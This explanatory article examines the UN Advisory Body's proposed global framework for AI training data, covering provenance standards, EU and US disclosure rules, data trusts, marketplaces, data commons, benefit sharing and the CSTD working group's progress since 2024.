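# The Global AI Data Framework proposed by the UN's advisory body on AI (Recommendation 6)

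## What did the UN advisory body propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The global AI data framework is a proposal for international principles, standards and sharing arrangements for training data, meaning the text, images, recordings and other records from which an AI model learns. It is the sixth of seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. No government or UN agency has set up the framework. The closest intergovernmental work is by a working group on data governance under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD). The group is scheduled to meet on 4–5 November 2026 to work on a progress report for the General Assembly, according to *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD.

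### The Advisory Body and its report

The UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for twelve months from 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and more than 2,000 people were considered. Members came from government, companies, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity. They wrote the final report in under three months and noted that it represented a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point. No government negotiated or voted on the report, which advises states but does not bind them.

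The Advisory Body published the report on 19 September 2024. *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), its summary from the same day, lists the other six recommendations: an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue at the UN, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build AI skills, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

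### The diagnosis

Developers train a model by running examples through it and adjusting it until its outputs fit the patterns in those examples. A model trained on little text in a language will handle that language badly, and one trained on the medical records of one population may work poorly for another. The Advisory Body considered data as vital to competing in AI as skilled staff and specialised chips, which tend to get more attention. It suggested that giving smaller firms access to good training data, and paying the people who hold or create that data, might matter more than anything else for a flourishing AI economy.

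The Advisory Body distinguished three problems with data. Misuse includes breaches of privacy. Missed use means that nobody uses data sets that already exist. Missing data means that few usable records exist for large parts of the world. For example, a useful farming model needs records of climate, soil and crop management together, and often nobody has collected them. The Advisory Body compared missing data to informal capital, the property that poor people hold without legal title. Someone with no record of their birth or payments may struggle to get credit or government benefits. Artificially generated data can fill only part of the gap.

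The one figure the advisory body gave for this imbalance is poorly supported. It wrote that about half of the leading data sets in health care come from a dozen organisations, nearly all of them in North America. Its footnote cites the Internet Health Report (2022), but the finding there that seems to match is not specific to health care. The report found that, across more than 26,000 research papers, over half of the data sets used to benchmark AI performance came from twelve institutions and companies in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. This shows concentration in the data that researchers across the whole field use to test models, but does not measure how much health data poorer countries lack.

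Where data does exist, newcomers may be unable to get it. The Advisory Body called the marketplaces for AI data "something of a 'wild west'", in which some companies take what they can and hide it inside opaque systems, while others sign exclusive contracts for proprietary data. An exclusive contract shuts out later entrants whatever they are willing to pay. The Advisory Body quoted a warning from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about "negative market outcomes" and attributed it to exclusive relationships of this kind. The CMA's *Update Paper* contains the quoted sentence but follows it with a broader concern about the growing presence of a small number of firms along the whole chain of AI production. According to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*, the CMA named three risks: that firms controlling critical inputs would restrict access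 to them, that incumbents would distort customers' choices, and that partnerships would entrench existing market power. Exclusive data contracts are one possible way to restrict an input, so the CMA's concern only partly supports the Advisory Body's diagnosis.

Some of these complaints are that companies take data too freely, while others are that too few people can access it, and a rule that fixes one problem can worsen the other. Governments outside the leading AI countries also had few places to discuss these issues. The Advisory Body sampled seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. It gave the governance of training data sets as an example of a subject those initiatives had neglected.

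### The race to the bottom

To show that the remedy has to be global, which none of this establishes, the Advisory Body relied on an argument about competition between countries. Without a global framework, it wrote, commercial competition "invites a race to the bottom between jurisdictions" on the conditions for access to data and its use, and only collective action could promote a race to the top. It did not spell out the steps, but presumably governments want AI investment, and developers that can choose where to gather data and train models favour places that impose few conditions. Governments that fear losing the business would then relax their own rules, and protection would fall everywhere, even if each government would have preferred strict rules for all.

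Each step depends on an assumption. The first is that data rules matter enough to companies choosing a location to weigh against electricity, chips, staff and customers. The second is that governments respond by loosening those rules, rather than offering subsidies or leaving the rules alone. The third is that a country with strict rules cannot protect itself by setting conditions on the models companies sell to its residents, wherever those models were trained. If a large market can set such conditions, a developer gains little by moving, and strict rules may spread instead.

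The Advisory Body gave no evidence for any of this. It named no country that had weakened its data rules to attract developers and no developer that had moved because of them. It also used the phrase "race to the bottom" several times about AI safety and regulation in general, again without an example. The paragraph that contains the argument opens by calling national and regional steps "promising", which fits poorly with a race to the bottom. The prediction may still be right, since governments clearly compete over AI, but it deserves less weight than the complaint about missing data, for which the Advisory Body could point to examples. In its comments on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), the US government had asked to see the assessments, research and data behind every recommendation.

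### From a principle to a recommendation

The idea of the framework began in the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023. Its third guiding principle was that rules for AI should develop alongside rules for data and efforts to encourage data commons, which are shared, governed collections of data that many parties can use. In the single paragraph on this principle, the Advisory Body called for legal and technical arrangements that would protect personal data while actively helping people to use it, and for public data collections on problems such as climate change, public health and crisis response. Elsewhere it mentioned data-exchange protocols that would let start-ups test and deploy their systems across borders. Yet its table of fifteen functions for international AI governance, from scientific assessment to enforcement, had no entry for data.

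The Advisory Body made Recommendation 6 in response to criticism from its consultations, which its final report summarises. Respondents objected that it had not explained how companies' practices in sourcing, using and not disclosing training data across borders threaten rights and concentrate economic power. Academics wanted data governance treated as a short-term priority. Civil society groups and international organisations asked for non-exclusive access to training data so that AI developers could compete fairly. Others remarked that there had been many schemes for wider data sharing but few had materialised.

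### The text of the recommendation

The recommendation has three clauses. Under clause (a), the framework would outline definitions and principles for the global governance of training data, partly by distilling existing good practice, and would promote cultural and linguistic diversity. Definitions matter because the reach of any rule depends on them. A duty to disclose training data means one thing if the term covers only the text that a model first learns from, and another if it also covers the human ratings that developers use to refine the model later. The Advisory Body proposed no definitions of its own, but it did list the principles it had in mind:

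- interoperability, the ability of data systems, or of different countries' data rules, to work together without being identical;
- stewardship, or responsible management of data on behalf of others;
- the preservation of privacy;
- empowerment;
- the enhancement of rights;
- support for local AI industries and research.

Empowerment, the least obvious of these, means giving people practical tools to permit limited uses of their data collectively, without losing their underlying rights. The Advisory Body explained that rights over data are mostly rights to stop something from happening. A patient can refuse to share a record, but will find it much harder to join a thousand other patients in permitting one use and forbidding the rest.

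Clause (b) covers common standards for the provenance and use of training data, "for transparent and rights-based accountability across jurisdictions". Provenance is the record of where data came from, the terms on which it was obtained and how it has changed since. Data4SDGs, a network concerned with data for the UN's development goals, considers such records necessary for tracing training data to its source and notes that they make fairness audits possible. Without them, an author or a patient in one country has little chance of finding out whether a developer in another has used their material, which makes any rights they have over it hard to enforce. The Advisory Body also wanted transparency about the cultural and linguistic make-up of training data, which would show who it leaves out.

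It is less clear who would write these standards. In Recommendation 3, the Advisory Body proposed an exchange to keep a register of AI definitions and standards, and insisted that the UN should not add to the many existing standards. In Recommendation 6, it asked for new common standards on data but did not explain how the two efforts would fit together.

Under clause (c), the framework would go beyond rules and institute "market-shaping" ways to look after and exchange data. The examples are data trusts, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms its owners set; well-governed marketplaces for anonymised data; and model agreements, which are template contracts for access across borders. Data commons could complement them. To illustrate the value of pooling, the Advisory Body described researchers combining disease records with weather data from many countries, while preserving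 privacy, to find health effects of climate change that separate data sets would not reveal. It expected the proposed global fund and skills network to help draft the templates and store and analyse the data, so this part of the framework would rely on two other recommendations that governments also had to accept.

### The limits, and the analogy with trade law

The Advisory Body set narrow limits on the framework. It would create no new data rights and would not prescribe how existing rights apply internationally. It would leave national and regional data protection law unchanged, and competition policy would stay with national and regional authorities. The results could be model contracts and "techno-legal arrangements" instead of binding law. The latter term presumably covers legal conditions that engineers build into software, such as a system that lets an outside developer train on a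 data set but not copy it. Negotiators would first agree on a framework of principles and definitions and then add protocols one by one, so governments that could not agree on payment for authors might still adopt a template for sharing crop data.

This caution suited the Advisory Body's mandate. Its terms of reference, printed in the interim report, required it to respect the prerogatives of states, regions and industry, and its consultations had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. But the limits make the framework's aims harder to achieve. The executive summary mentions "fair compensation to data subjects", the people whom data describes, but a framework that adds no rights cannot secure payment for someone whose own country's law gives them no claim to it. Template contracts mostly help those who already have something to withhold. Similarly, if a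 country gains by undercutting its neighbours in a race to the bottom, a voluntary template does not remove that gain. Voluntary texts work better when countries already want compatible rules and lack only a common draft.

Trade law has many such problems, which helps to explain why the Advisory Body named the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) as a body that might start the process. UNCITRAL drafts model laws and other texts for cross-border commerce that governments can write into their own statutes. The Advisory Body pointed to its work on electronic commerce, cloud computing and identity management. In effect, the Advisory Body was claiming that a UN body can ease dealings between different legal systems by supplying common drafts, without a single world code, and that it could do for training data what UNCITRAL has done for trade.

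The comparison with trade works well for model agreements, because a hospital in one country and a developer in another, like a seller and a buyer, both want a deal and need terms that hold in both places. It is weaker when the people affected never enter into a contract, such as a writer whose pages a developer has copied from the web. Copyright and privacy then matter more than commercial terms. The Advisory Body seems to have seen this, since it noted that the World Intellectual Property Organization was already considering copyright and the protection of Indigenous knowledge. It wanted that organisation, the OECD and the World Trade Organization to support the process. It also noted that the CSTD and the UN Statistical Commission had data for development on their agendas. It named UNCITRAL only as an example of a "relevant agency", leaving the choice open.

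### What the Advisory Body left open

The Advisory Body wrote that the full details of the framework were beyond its scope, and the report describes it in less detail than the recommendations around it. The report gives an indicative cost of $350 million to $1 billion a year for the global fund, but no cost or funding source for the framework. The scientific panel would start with 30 to 50 members and run for an initial three to five years. For the framework, the Advisory Body asked for a process involving "a variety of actors", including countries at different levels of development, but did not say who would have a seat or a vote, when the work would begin or when it should finish.

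The proposal also lacks a way to enforce the framework. The Advisory Body wanted a design that would keep commercial interests from capturing the framework and weakening people's rights, but assigned nobody to watch for this. It also didn't say what would happen to a developer that ignored the provenance standards. The proposed AI office in the Secretariat would support the framework only "to the extent required", and the list of possible tasks for the office's first year includes the scientific panel, the policy dialogue, the standards exchange, the skills network and the fund, but not the framework.

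## How would the framework's standards and data-sharing mechanisms work?

### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is a set of entries that stays with a data set. Whoever collects the data fills in the first entries, and each organisation that later cleans, labels or merges the data adds its own. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight kinds of entry: source, history, legal rights, privacy protection, age, type, intended use and restrictions. For a collection of speech recordings, the record would show who made them, what the speakers agreed to, who transcribed them, whether a company may use them commercially and which country the files are stored in.

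A regulator can check a developer's assurances against such a record. IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards aims to enhance quality* describes a US case in which the Federal Trade Commission found that the company Everalbum had deceived its users by training a facial recognition tool on photos uploaded to its app. The commission ordered Everalbum to delete its algorithms, partly because the company could not show in which states it had obtained valid consent. A community with access to the record could likewise compare the uses it had permitted with the uses a developer reported.

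*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) points out that developers assemble much training data from dozens or hundreds of sources, and that the licensing information is often missing, wrong or impossible to verify. Technology can solve only part of this problem. A cryptographic signature can prove that nobody has altered a voice recording since someone signed it, but not that the speaker consented to its use. Somebody still has to keep the consent forms and let an auditor see them.

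### Existing disclosure rules

The European Union's AI Act already requires everyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers of open-source models, to publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training, including the later adjustments that refine a model's behaviour. Developers must name the large public data sets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

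To protect trade secrets, the Commission limited what developers must disclose. They don't have to identify individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text, images or audio only in very broad ranges. They disclose little about licensed data, and they name other private data sets only if the public already knows of them. A novelist could therefore learn that a developer had scraped a particular website, but not whether the developer had used her book. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders' questions about domains missing from the list, but doesn't require it.

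*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The obligation to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the count predates enforcement, it doesn't show how well the rule works when developers face penalties.

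The United States is preparing a voluntary template for describing data sets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the description into seven fields. To claim conformity, a developer has to fill in only the field that identifies the data set. Provenance and governance are recommended, and the other four fields, including usage rights, are optional. This is weaker than NIST's earlier outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), which recommended filling in every field. A more detailed default version of the new template requires the provenance field but leaves the chain of custody within it optional. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. It plans to submit the final text to a US committee, which may then propose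 it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

OASIS, a consortium that writes open technical standards, is developing a machine-readable format that would let companies automatically check where data came from and how it may be used. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first draft to public review until 12 June 2026. The format grew out of work by the Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, and would be most useful to firms that exchange data with suppliers and customers. More standards are coming. In October, NISO (2026), which writes standards for libraries and publishers, announced a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems.

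A common standard would have to connect documents that describe different things. An EU summary covers one model and all its training data, whereas a NIST or OASIS record covers one data set, which may feed many models. If every data set had a permanent identifier and developers cited it in their model summaries, a speaker could trace a model back to the recordings. However, the EU asks for the least detail about licensed and private data, which trusts and marketplaces would mostly handle.

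Countries also differ in what they require. Amironesei and Dunietz address this by letting anyone write a "profile" of the template for a sector or region, which can add requirements but never remove them. A global standard could similarly set a minimum and let countries build on it. Agreeing on a useful minimum would be harder, since NIST's requires little more than identifying the data set.

### Data trusts and data fiduciaries

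Provenance standards document what happened to data, while a data trust lets people decide how their data is used. Suppose 2,000 speakers of a language with little written text record sentences for a speech data set. They agree to let developers use the recordings to build speech recognition for health and farming services, but not to clone anyone's voice. They keep their legal rights and appoint trustees to control access on these terms.

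A developer abroad then applies to the trustees and explains what it wants to build. The trustees compare the plan with the speakers' terms and, if it fits, sign a licence. They might let the developer train its model on a server they control, so that the developer never receives a copy of the recordings. Afterwards they check the server's logs and collect whatever the licence promises, such as a fee or free use of the finished system. The speakers also gain if the model understands their language better than one trained without the recordings.

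The Advisory Body favoured trusts because managing permissions takes more time, technical expertise and confidence than most people have. Trustees can do this work for thousands of contributors. But they need a legal framework that recognises their authority, and trust law is much less developed in some countries than in others. They also need money for staff and secure computers, and for lawyers if a foreign developer breaks the licence.

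If a speaker withdraws her consent, the trustees can remove her recordings from the collection, but this does not change a model already trained on them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the recordings, which may cost far more than the licence did. The contract therefore has to specify whether a withdrawal affects existing models or only future ones. The Advisory Body did not address this. It described data trusts as still in development and gave no example of one that had supplied data for an AI model.

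Participants in UN consultations in Bangalore and Pretoria proposed a related arrangement called a data fiduciary, according to a submission to the CSTD by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2026). A data fiduciary would be a neutral intermediary between data providers and users that limits extraction and secures a fair return, whereas a trustee acts for the contributors. To show the need for a fiduciary, participants cited AI4Bharat, an Indian language-technology project that they said had gained a lot from public language data without giving comparable value back. Any international text would need to define the term carefully, because India's 2023 data protection law uses "data fiduciary" for any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, whether or not it is neutral.

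### Marketplaces for anonymised data

A marketplace would suit owners who want to sell data without supervising each use. A hospital might remove patients' names from its records and offer the records at a set price. The marketplace operator would check the provenance record and the anonymisation, and a developer would pay and receive the data under a standard licence. This is attractive because data protection rules such as the EU's do not apply to truly anonymous data, so the arrangement depends on how well the anonymisation works.

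Removing names from a data set is often not enough to protect people's privacy. If only one woman in a small town was born on a certain date and has a certain job, anyone who knows those facts can find her record. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set. Buyers in a marketplace can also combine the data sets they buy, so two that are safe separately may expose people together.

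AI increases the privacy risks of sharing data in two ways. First, a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early language model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Second, models can work out who people are from indirect clues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models infer traits such as location and income from Reddit posts. The models were up to 85% accurate, and standard tools for anonymising text did little to stop them. Models have become much more capable since then. Speech is especially hard to anonymise because the voice itself can identify the speaker.

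A marketplace could forbid buyers from re-identifying anyone, keep the data on a secure server, or add statistical noise that hides each individual's contribution. But a ban is hard to police, a secure server needs staff and computing power, and noise makes the data less accurate. Accuracy falls most for small groups, whose members are also the easiest to single out. These groups are often missing from existing training data, and the framework was meant to help them.

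Anonymity also conflicts with provenance. To prove that a patient consented, or to pay her, someone must be able to link her to the record, and anonymisation is meant to break that link. A trusted third party could keep the key, but the data would then be only pseudonymous, and in the EU, for example, data protection law would still apply to whoever could reverse the process. A marketplace that combined consent, payment and anonymity would need an intermediary much like the trustees in a data trust.

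### Model agreements and techno-legal protocols

A model agreement would save a hospital or language archive from writing a cross-border contract from scratch. An agency such as UNCITRAL would publish the text, and the parties would fill in the data set, the permitted uses, the price, the storage period and the rules on passing the data to others. They would also specify how to settle disputes. They could choose arbitration, for example, since courts in most countries enforce foreign awards under a 1958 UN convention. National law would still determine whether the data may leave the country, so the template would need alternative clauses for different legal systems.

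Some ready-made licences already exist. ODET mentions one developed with community input to guide ethical data sharing. It calls this the "Nudu Open License", but its link leads to the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License for African data sets. Such licences show that people can adapt standard terms to local wishes, but not that a small organisation could enforce those terms against a large company on another continent.

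Under a techno-legal protocol, a developer might log in with a verified identity and state its purpose, which a server would compare with the permissions in the provenance record. If the purpose was permitted, the server would open the data for training, log each use and end access when the licence expired. Software is good at enforcing conditions on the server, such as who may log in and for how long, but it cannot detect whether the developer stated its purpose honestly or how the developer uses the finished model. A protocol can make breaches rarer and easier to prove, but a court or arbitrator would still have to deal with them.

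### Data commons in practice

A data commons lets its users share data without negotiating each exchange. ODET consulted people in Bangalore and Pretoria in 2025 on how to build one, and in February 2026 it convened operators of existing commons and members of the CSTD's working group on data governance. ODET's submission relies mainly on participants' accounts, so it is better evidence of the problems they met than of how well their projects worked.

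The Malawi Voice Data Commons began with almost no usable data. Its organisers collected and standardised thousands of voice recordings in areas with slow internet connections, then used them to train speech recognition. People can now report an emergency by calling a free number from a basic mobile phone, and the system transcribes the report and sends it to local responders. This includes people whom conventional reporting systems exclude because they cannot read, own no smartphone or do not speak the dominant language. The organisers keep the training recordings long term but typically delete emergency reports after use. ODET considers this separation the project's most transferable feature. ODET gives no figures on how accurate the transcriptions are or how quickly help arrives.

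Over two decades, staff of the Amazon Rainforest Evolution Index, led by the CERTI Amazônia Institute in Brazil, have combined records of deforestation, land use and rivers from many institutions. The collection now supports a language model specialised in the Amazon. Data were plentiful but incompatible, so much of the work has gone into reconciling formats and repairing connections when a source changes its own. Sharing data between Amazonian countries also requires compatible laws and standards. The framework could help with the laws and standards, but someone would still have to maintain the connections every year.

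African researchers can use a South African speech recognition data set for free, while others pay a fee that goes towards creating more local data.

Funding was a problem in every case ODET examined. Grants will pay for a pilot, but a public service needs staff, storage and updates for as long as people depend on it. Malawi's system still lacks an institution to turn it from a grant-funded project into national infrastructure. ODET wants governments and international funders to treat such data sets as public assets and finance them over the long term. Without long-term funding, most of the commons that a framework helps to start could shut down.

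Legal rights to data do not guarantee access either. South Africa's access to information law of 2000 forbids officials from asking people to justify their requests, but participants in Pretoria said officials often ask anyway. They also said that data scientists could not get basic records such as urban plans. Officials reportedly published documents almost only as PDFs and routinely refused requests for formats that software can process easily. A commons that relies on public data therefore needs officials who are trained and instructed to release it.

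### Dividing the benefits

Even a well-funded commons has to decide who should gain when a developer makes money from its data. ODET identifies tracing as the main technical obstacle, because it is hard to tell how much each data set contributed to a model trained on several. A provenance record can show that a data set was used to train a model, but not how much difference it made.

Suppose a speech model interprets 50% of sentences correctly without data set A or B, 60% with either one alone, and 80% with both. If the developer adds A first, A contributes 10 percentage points and B contributes 20. If the developer adds B first, the figures are reversed. Neither order is more correct, because part of the improvement comes from combining the data sets.

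Simple payment rules fail when data sets are worth more together than separately. Suppose two owners' data sets each improve a model's performance by 10 points alone, but by 30 points together. If the developer pays each owner for what their data achieves alone, the payments cover only 20 of the 30 points. If it pays each for what the model would lose without their data, the payments cover 40. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each data set adds when it is included first and when it is included second. This gives each owner 15 points, for a total of 30. However, the developer must know how the model performs with every combination of data sets. Two data sets have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and measuring each one directly would mean training a separate model. Developers can estimate the values with less computation, but the owners may dispute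 the estimates.

Overlapping data creates the opposite problem. If datasets A and B contain much the same recordings, the model might reach 60% accuracy with either one and only 60% with both. The developer could then truthfully tell each owner that it doesn't need their data. Even if everyone agreed on how much each dataset contributed to accuracy, that wouldn't determine its share of the profit, which also depends on engineering, marketing and the rest of the training data.

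The South African data set avoids these calculations by charging for access. The owner needs to know only who wants the data and which price applies to them. Because the owner sets the price before anyone trains a model, nobody has to work out later what the recordings contributed. ODET recommends that the CSTD look more closely at this approach for that reason.

The owner has to guess the right price, though. An owner who charges a developer $20,000 for a data set keeps the money if the product fails, but gets nothing more if it earns $20 million. A high fee can shut out a university in Bolivia as well as a wealthy company. Charging users different prices gives companies a reason to obtain the data through someone who gets it free, so the owner must check who users are and stop them from passing on copies. Charging also does not help people whose recordings developers have already scraped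 from the web. ODET does not report the size of the South African fee or the income from it, so the case does not show whether charging could replace a grant when it ends.

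## What have governments done with the idea since 2024?

Governments have not adopted the framework, but three days after the Advisory Body published its final report, they agreed to start a wider discussion about data. On 22 September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1), which has as an annex the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a political agreement on digital technology. In the Compact, governments asked the CSTD to set up a working group on data governance (the Working Group), which has been drafting a report since.

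### The Compact and Recommendation 6

Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months when the Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September, so the Compact cannot simply be a response to Recommendation 6. They could have drawn on the interim report of December 2023, but it contained only a general principle about data governance and data commons. ODET lists the final report and the Compact in a series of UN documents on digital cooperation that began in 2019. The two clearly drew on the same earlier work, but this does not show that one led to the other.

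The Compact has five objectives, and most of its specific commitments have a deadline of 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The fourth objective is data governance and the fifth is international governance of AI. Recommendation 6 belongs to both, but governments sent data governance to the CSTD and dealt with AI separately. For AI, the General Assembly established a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to the CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026). The panel and the dialogue resemble other recommendations by the Advisory Body, so governments did act on parts of its programme, but not on the training-data framework.

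Clause (a) of Recommendation 6 calls for definitions and principles for training data. Governments promised in the Compact to develop common definitions, classifications and standards for data in general. Such a standard might ensure that hospitals in two countries record a diagnosis in the same way, which would help a developer train a model on both sets of records. It would not define training data or establish the developer's obligations to the patients.

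The gap is wider for clause (b), on provenance. Governments committed to standards for metadata, the information that describes a data set, which could include a record of its origin. But the standards were mainly meant to make data easier to share and to prevent bias. The Advisory Body also wanted people to be able to hold a developer in another country to account for using their material, but none of the commitments that Digital Watch summarises would require a developer to disclose its sources.

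On data exchange, the subject of clause (c), governments agreed to promote open data and to consult further on how data can cross borders "with trust". In the Compact's chapter on AI, they also agreed to form partnerships that would give developing countries more access to open training data and computing power. The CSTD used much the same wording in a draft resolution in April 2026. Open data helps a start-up that cannot afford a licence, but it does not suit speakers of a small language who want to charge foreign companies for their recordings or forbid voice cloning. The Advisory Body proposed data trusts, marketplaces and model agreements for such cases. None of these appears in Digital Watch's account of the data commitments, and neither does a dedicated framework for training data or any role for UNCITRAL.

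The Compact goes further than Recommendation 6 in other respects. Governments negotiated it, named a body to continue the work and set a date for its report. They also put benefit sharing on that body's agenda, whereas the Advisory Body had mentioned fair compensation without proposing a way to agree on it.

### The mandate in paragraphs 48 and 49

In paragraph 48 of the Compact, which ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces, governments promised to promote interoperability between national, regional and international data policies. They encouraged the Working Group to make recommendations, which "may include" four subjects:

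- "fundamental principles of data governance";
- interoperable data systems, from the national to the international level;
- how to share the benefits of data;
- ways to support "safe, secure and trusted data flows", including across borders.

The word "may" lets the group drop any of these. Training data could come under all four. For example, a principle on consent would apply to voice recordings, and rules on interoperability could cover the format of provenance records. But governments did not mention AI in the paragraph, and they limited the discussion to data governance "as relevant for development", so the Working Group could fulfil its mandate without addressing training data.

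In paragraph 49, governments said they would build on the group's results, and on the work of other bodies, as they pursue "common understandings for data governance". They did not promise to adopt the group's recommendations or to negotiate an agreement based on them.

### Data contracts and other forums

The Advisory Body had suggested that UNCITRAL might start the process. UNCITRAL has a related project, but it predates Recommendation 6. By 2024, its Working Group IV, which handles electronic commerce, was drafting default rules for data provision contracts, under which one party supplies data to another. It was still revising them in 2025.

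Default rules fill the gaps in a contract. For example, if a hospital licenses records to a developer and the contract does not cover sharing them with a partner, a default rule could settle whether the developer may do so and prevent a dispute. Default rules are closer to the Advisory Body's model agreements than anything in the Compact is, although a model agreement is a complete text that the parties choose to sign. The rules would apply to sales of weather readings as well as to training data.

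In March 2026, 65 of the World Trade Organization's 166 members signed an agreement on electronic commerce, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), a review from DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de internet domain. The agreement gives electronic contracts and signatures the same status as paper ones, which would help the parties to a cross-border data licence. It takes effect among the signatories once 45 of them have ratified it. The initiative behind the agreement dates from 2019, so even a text on invoices, signatures and customs duties took seven years, and most members have not signed it.

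A new body in Beijing may also compete for part of the framework's role. The World Data Organisation, founded on 31 March 2026, is formally non-governmental, but China's president, Xi Jinping, sent its founding meeting a message of support. According to *China Daily*, as quoted by DENIC, the organisation will recommend standards, coordinate policy and act as a "trust anchor" for data crossing borders, but will not make binding rules. It published neither its charter nor a list of founding members at its launch, so it is hard to judge how it would treat training data. Muhammadou Kah, a Gambian ambassador and one of the Working Group's vice-chairs, attended the launch.

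### Who sits in the Working Group and how it decides

The Working Group has 54 members, half of them governments. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists 27 states, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany, Brazil and seven African countries. The other members are eight people from business, eight from civil society, seven academics and four from technical bodies such as the engineering association IEEE. Microsoft and Alibaba each have an employee in the group, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not.

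Thirty international organisations are observers to the group, including UNCITRAL, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and the UN Statistical Commission. The Advisory Body had mentioned all five in connection with its framework. Observers can attend the plenary meetings and contribute to the work, so the group has access to the expertise the Advisory Body wanted, but the group's task is broader than the one the Advisory Body had in mind.

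The group adopted its rules in July 2025. The CSTD (2025) had suggested terms of reference that included developing fundamental principles of data governance as an explicit aim. After a dispute, members approved shorter terms that simply refer to paragraph 48.

Members work by consensus, so a few determined objectors can keep a recommendation out of the agreed text. They also try to agree on how to describe their differences. If they can't agree on an issue, the chair adds a "Chair's note" to the report. The chair must explain the competing views evenly and may not present any of them as the majority or minority view. Members can comment on the note. This allows the group to finish a report despite its disagreements, but it makes the report less informative, because a reader could not tell, for example, whether four members or half the group had opposed a common provenance standard.

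Between meetings, work is divided into four tracks, one for each subject in paragraph 48. One government and one non-governmental member lead each track. Tanzania and Alejandro Saucedo of the retailer Zalando lead the track on principles, and Indonesia and Renata Ávila of the Open Knowledge Foundation lead the one on interoperability. Brazil and Nick Ashton-Hart of the consultancy APCO lead the track on benefits, and Ecuador and the computer scientist Wendy Hall lead the one on data flows.

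The group's first chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died shortly before its third meeting, in September 2025. The CSTD's steering committee, the Bureau, nominated Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization, as interim chair. Patriota was still leading the group in April 2026.

### From terms of reference to a first draft

| Meeting | Date | Main business |
|---|---|---|
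| First | 1–2 May 2025 | Debate on the terms of reference |
| Second | 3–4 July 2025 | Approval of the terms of reference and work plan |
| Third | 15–16 September 2025 | Summaries of survey replies on the four subjects |
| Fourth | November 2025 | Structure of the report and next steps |
| Fifth | 2–3 March 2026 | Working papers and outline of the report |
| Sixth | 18–19 June 2026 | First draft of the report |
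| Seventh | 8–9 September 2026 (scheduled) | Preparation of the report |
| Eighth | 4–5 November 2026 (scheduled) | Preparation of the report |

The group started slowly. In May 2025 its secretariat asked for volunteers to write three background papers, on how to define data, how to classify it and how it affects development. More than 20 people offered to help, but some members objected that the group had not yet agreed on its terms of reference, and Major suspended the work.

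Later meetings were also delayed. Members had planned to work on a draft report in February 2026 and hold a sixth meeting in April, before the CSTD's annual session. Instead, the fifth meeting took place in March, and its agenda still focused on the outline, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* shows that members did not discuss a "zero draft", the UN's term for a first full text, until June. The July 2025 work plan listed no meetings after the sixth.

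The most detailed material before the zero draft came from the tracks' surveys of members and observers in August 2025. The secretariat's summary on data flows drew on 25 replies and described several ways to share data safely, such as using data intermediaries, which include data trusts and data fiduciaries. The 31 respondents on interoperability favoured cooperation without identical laws, much as the Advisory Body had. Their replies also included a warning that making data systems compatible could lower protection standards and strengthen dominant companies.

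The group is much further from a method for dividing benefits. The summary of 23 replies on that subject counted social, cultural and environmental gains as benefits, alongside money. It also described a need for more research into who now gains from data. The 28 replies on principles produced a proposed baseline centred on people's rights and a list of conflicts between principles, such as openness and privacy. The summaries record what respondents wrote in 2025. Members had agreed only that the summaries would keep changing as more contributions arrived.

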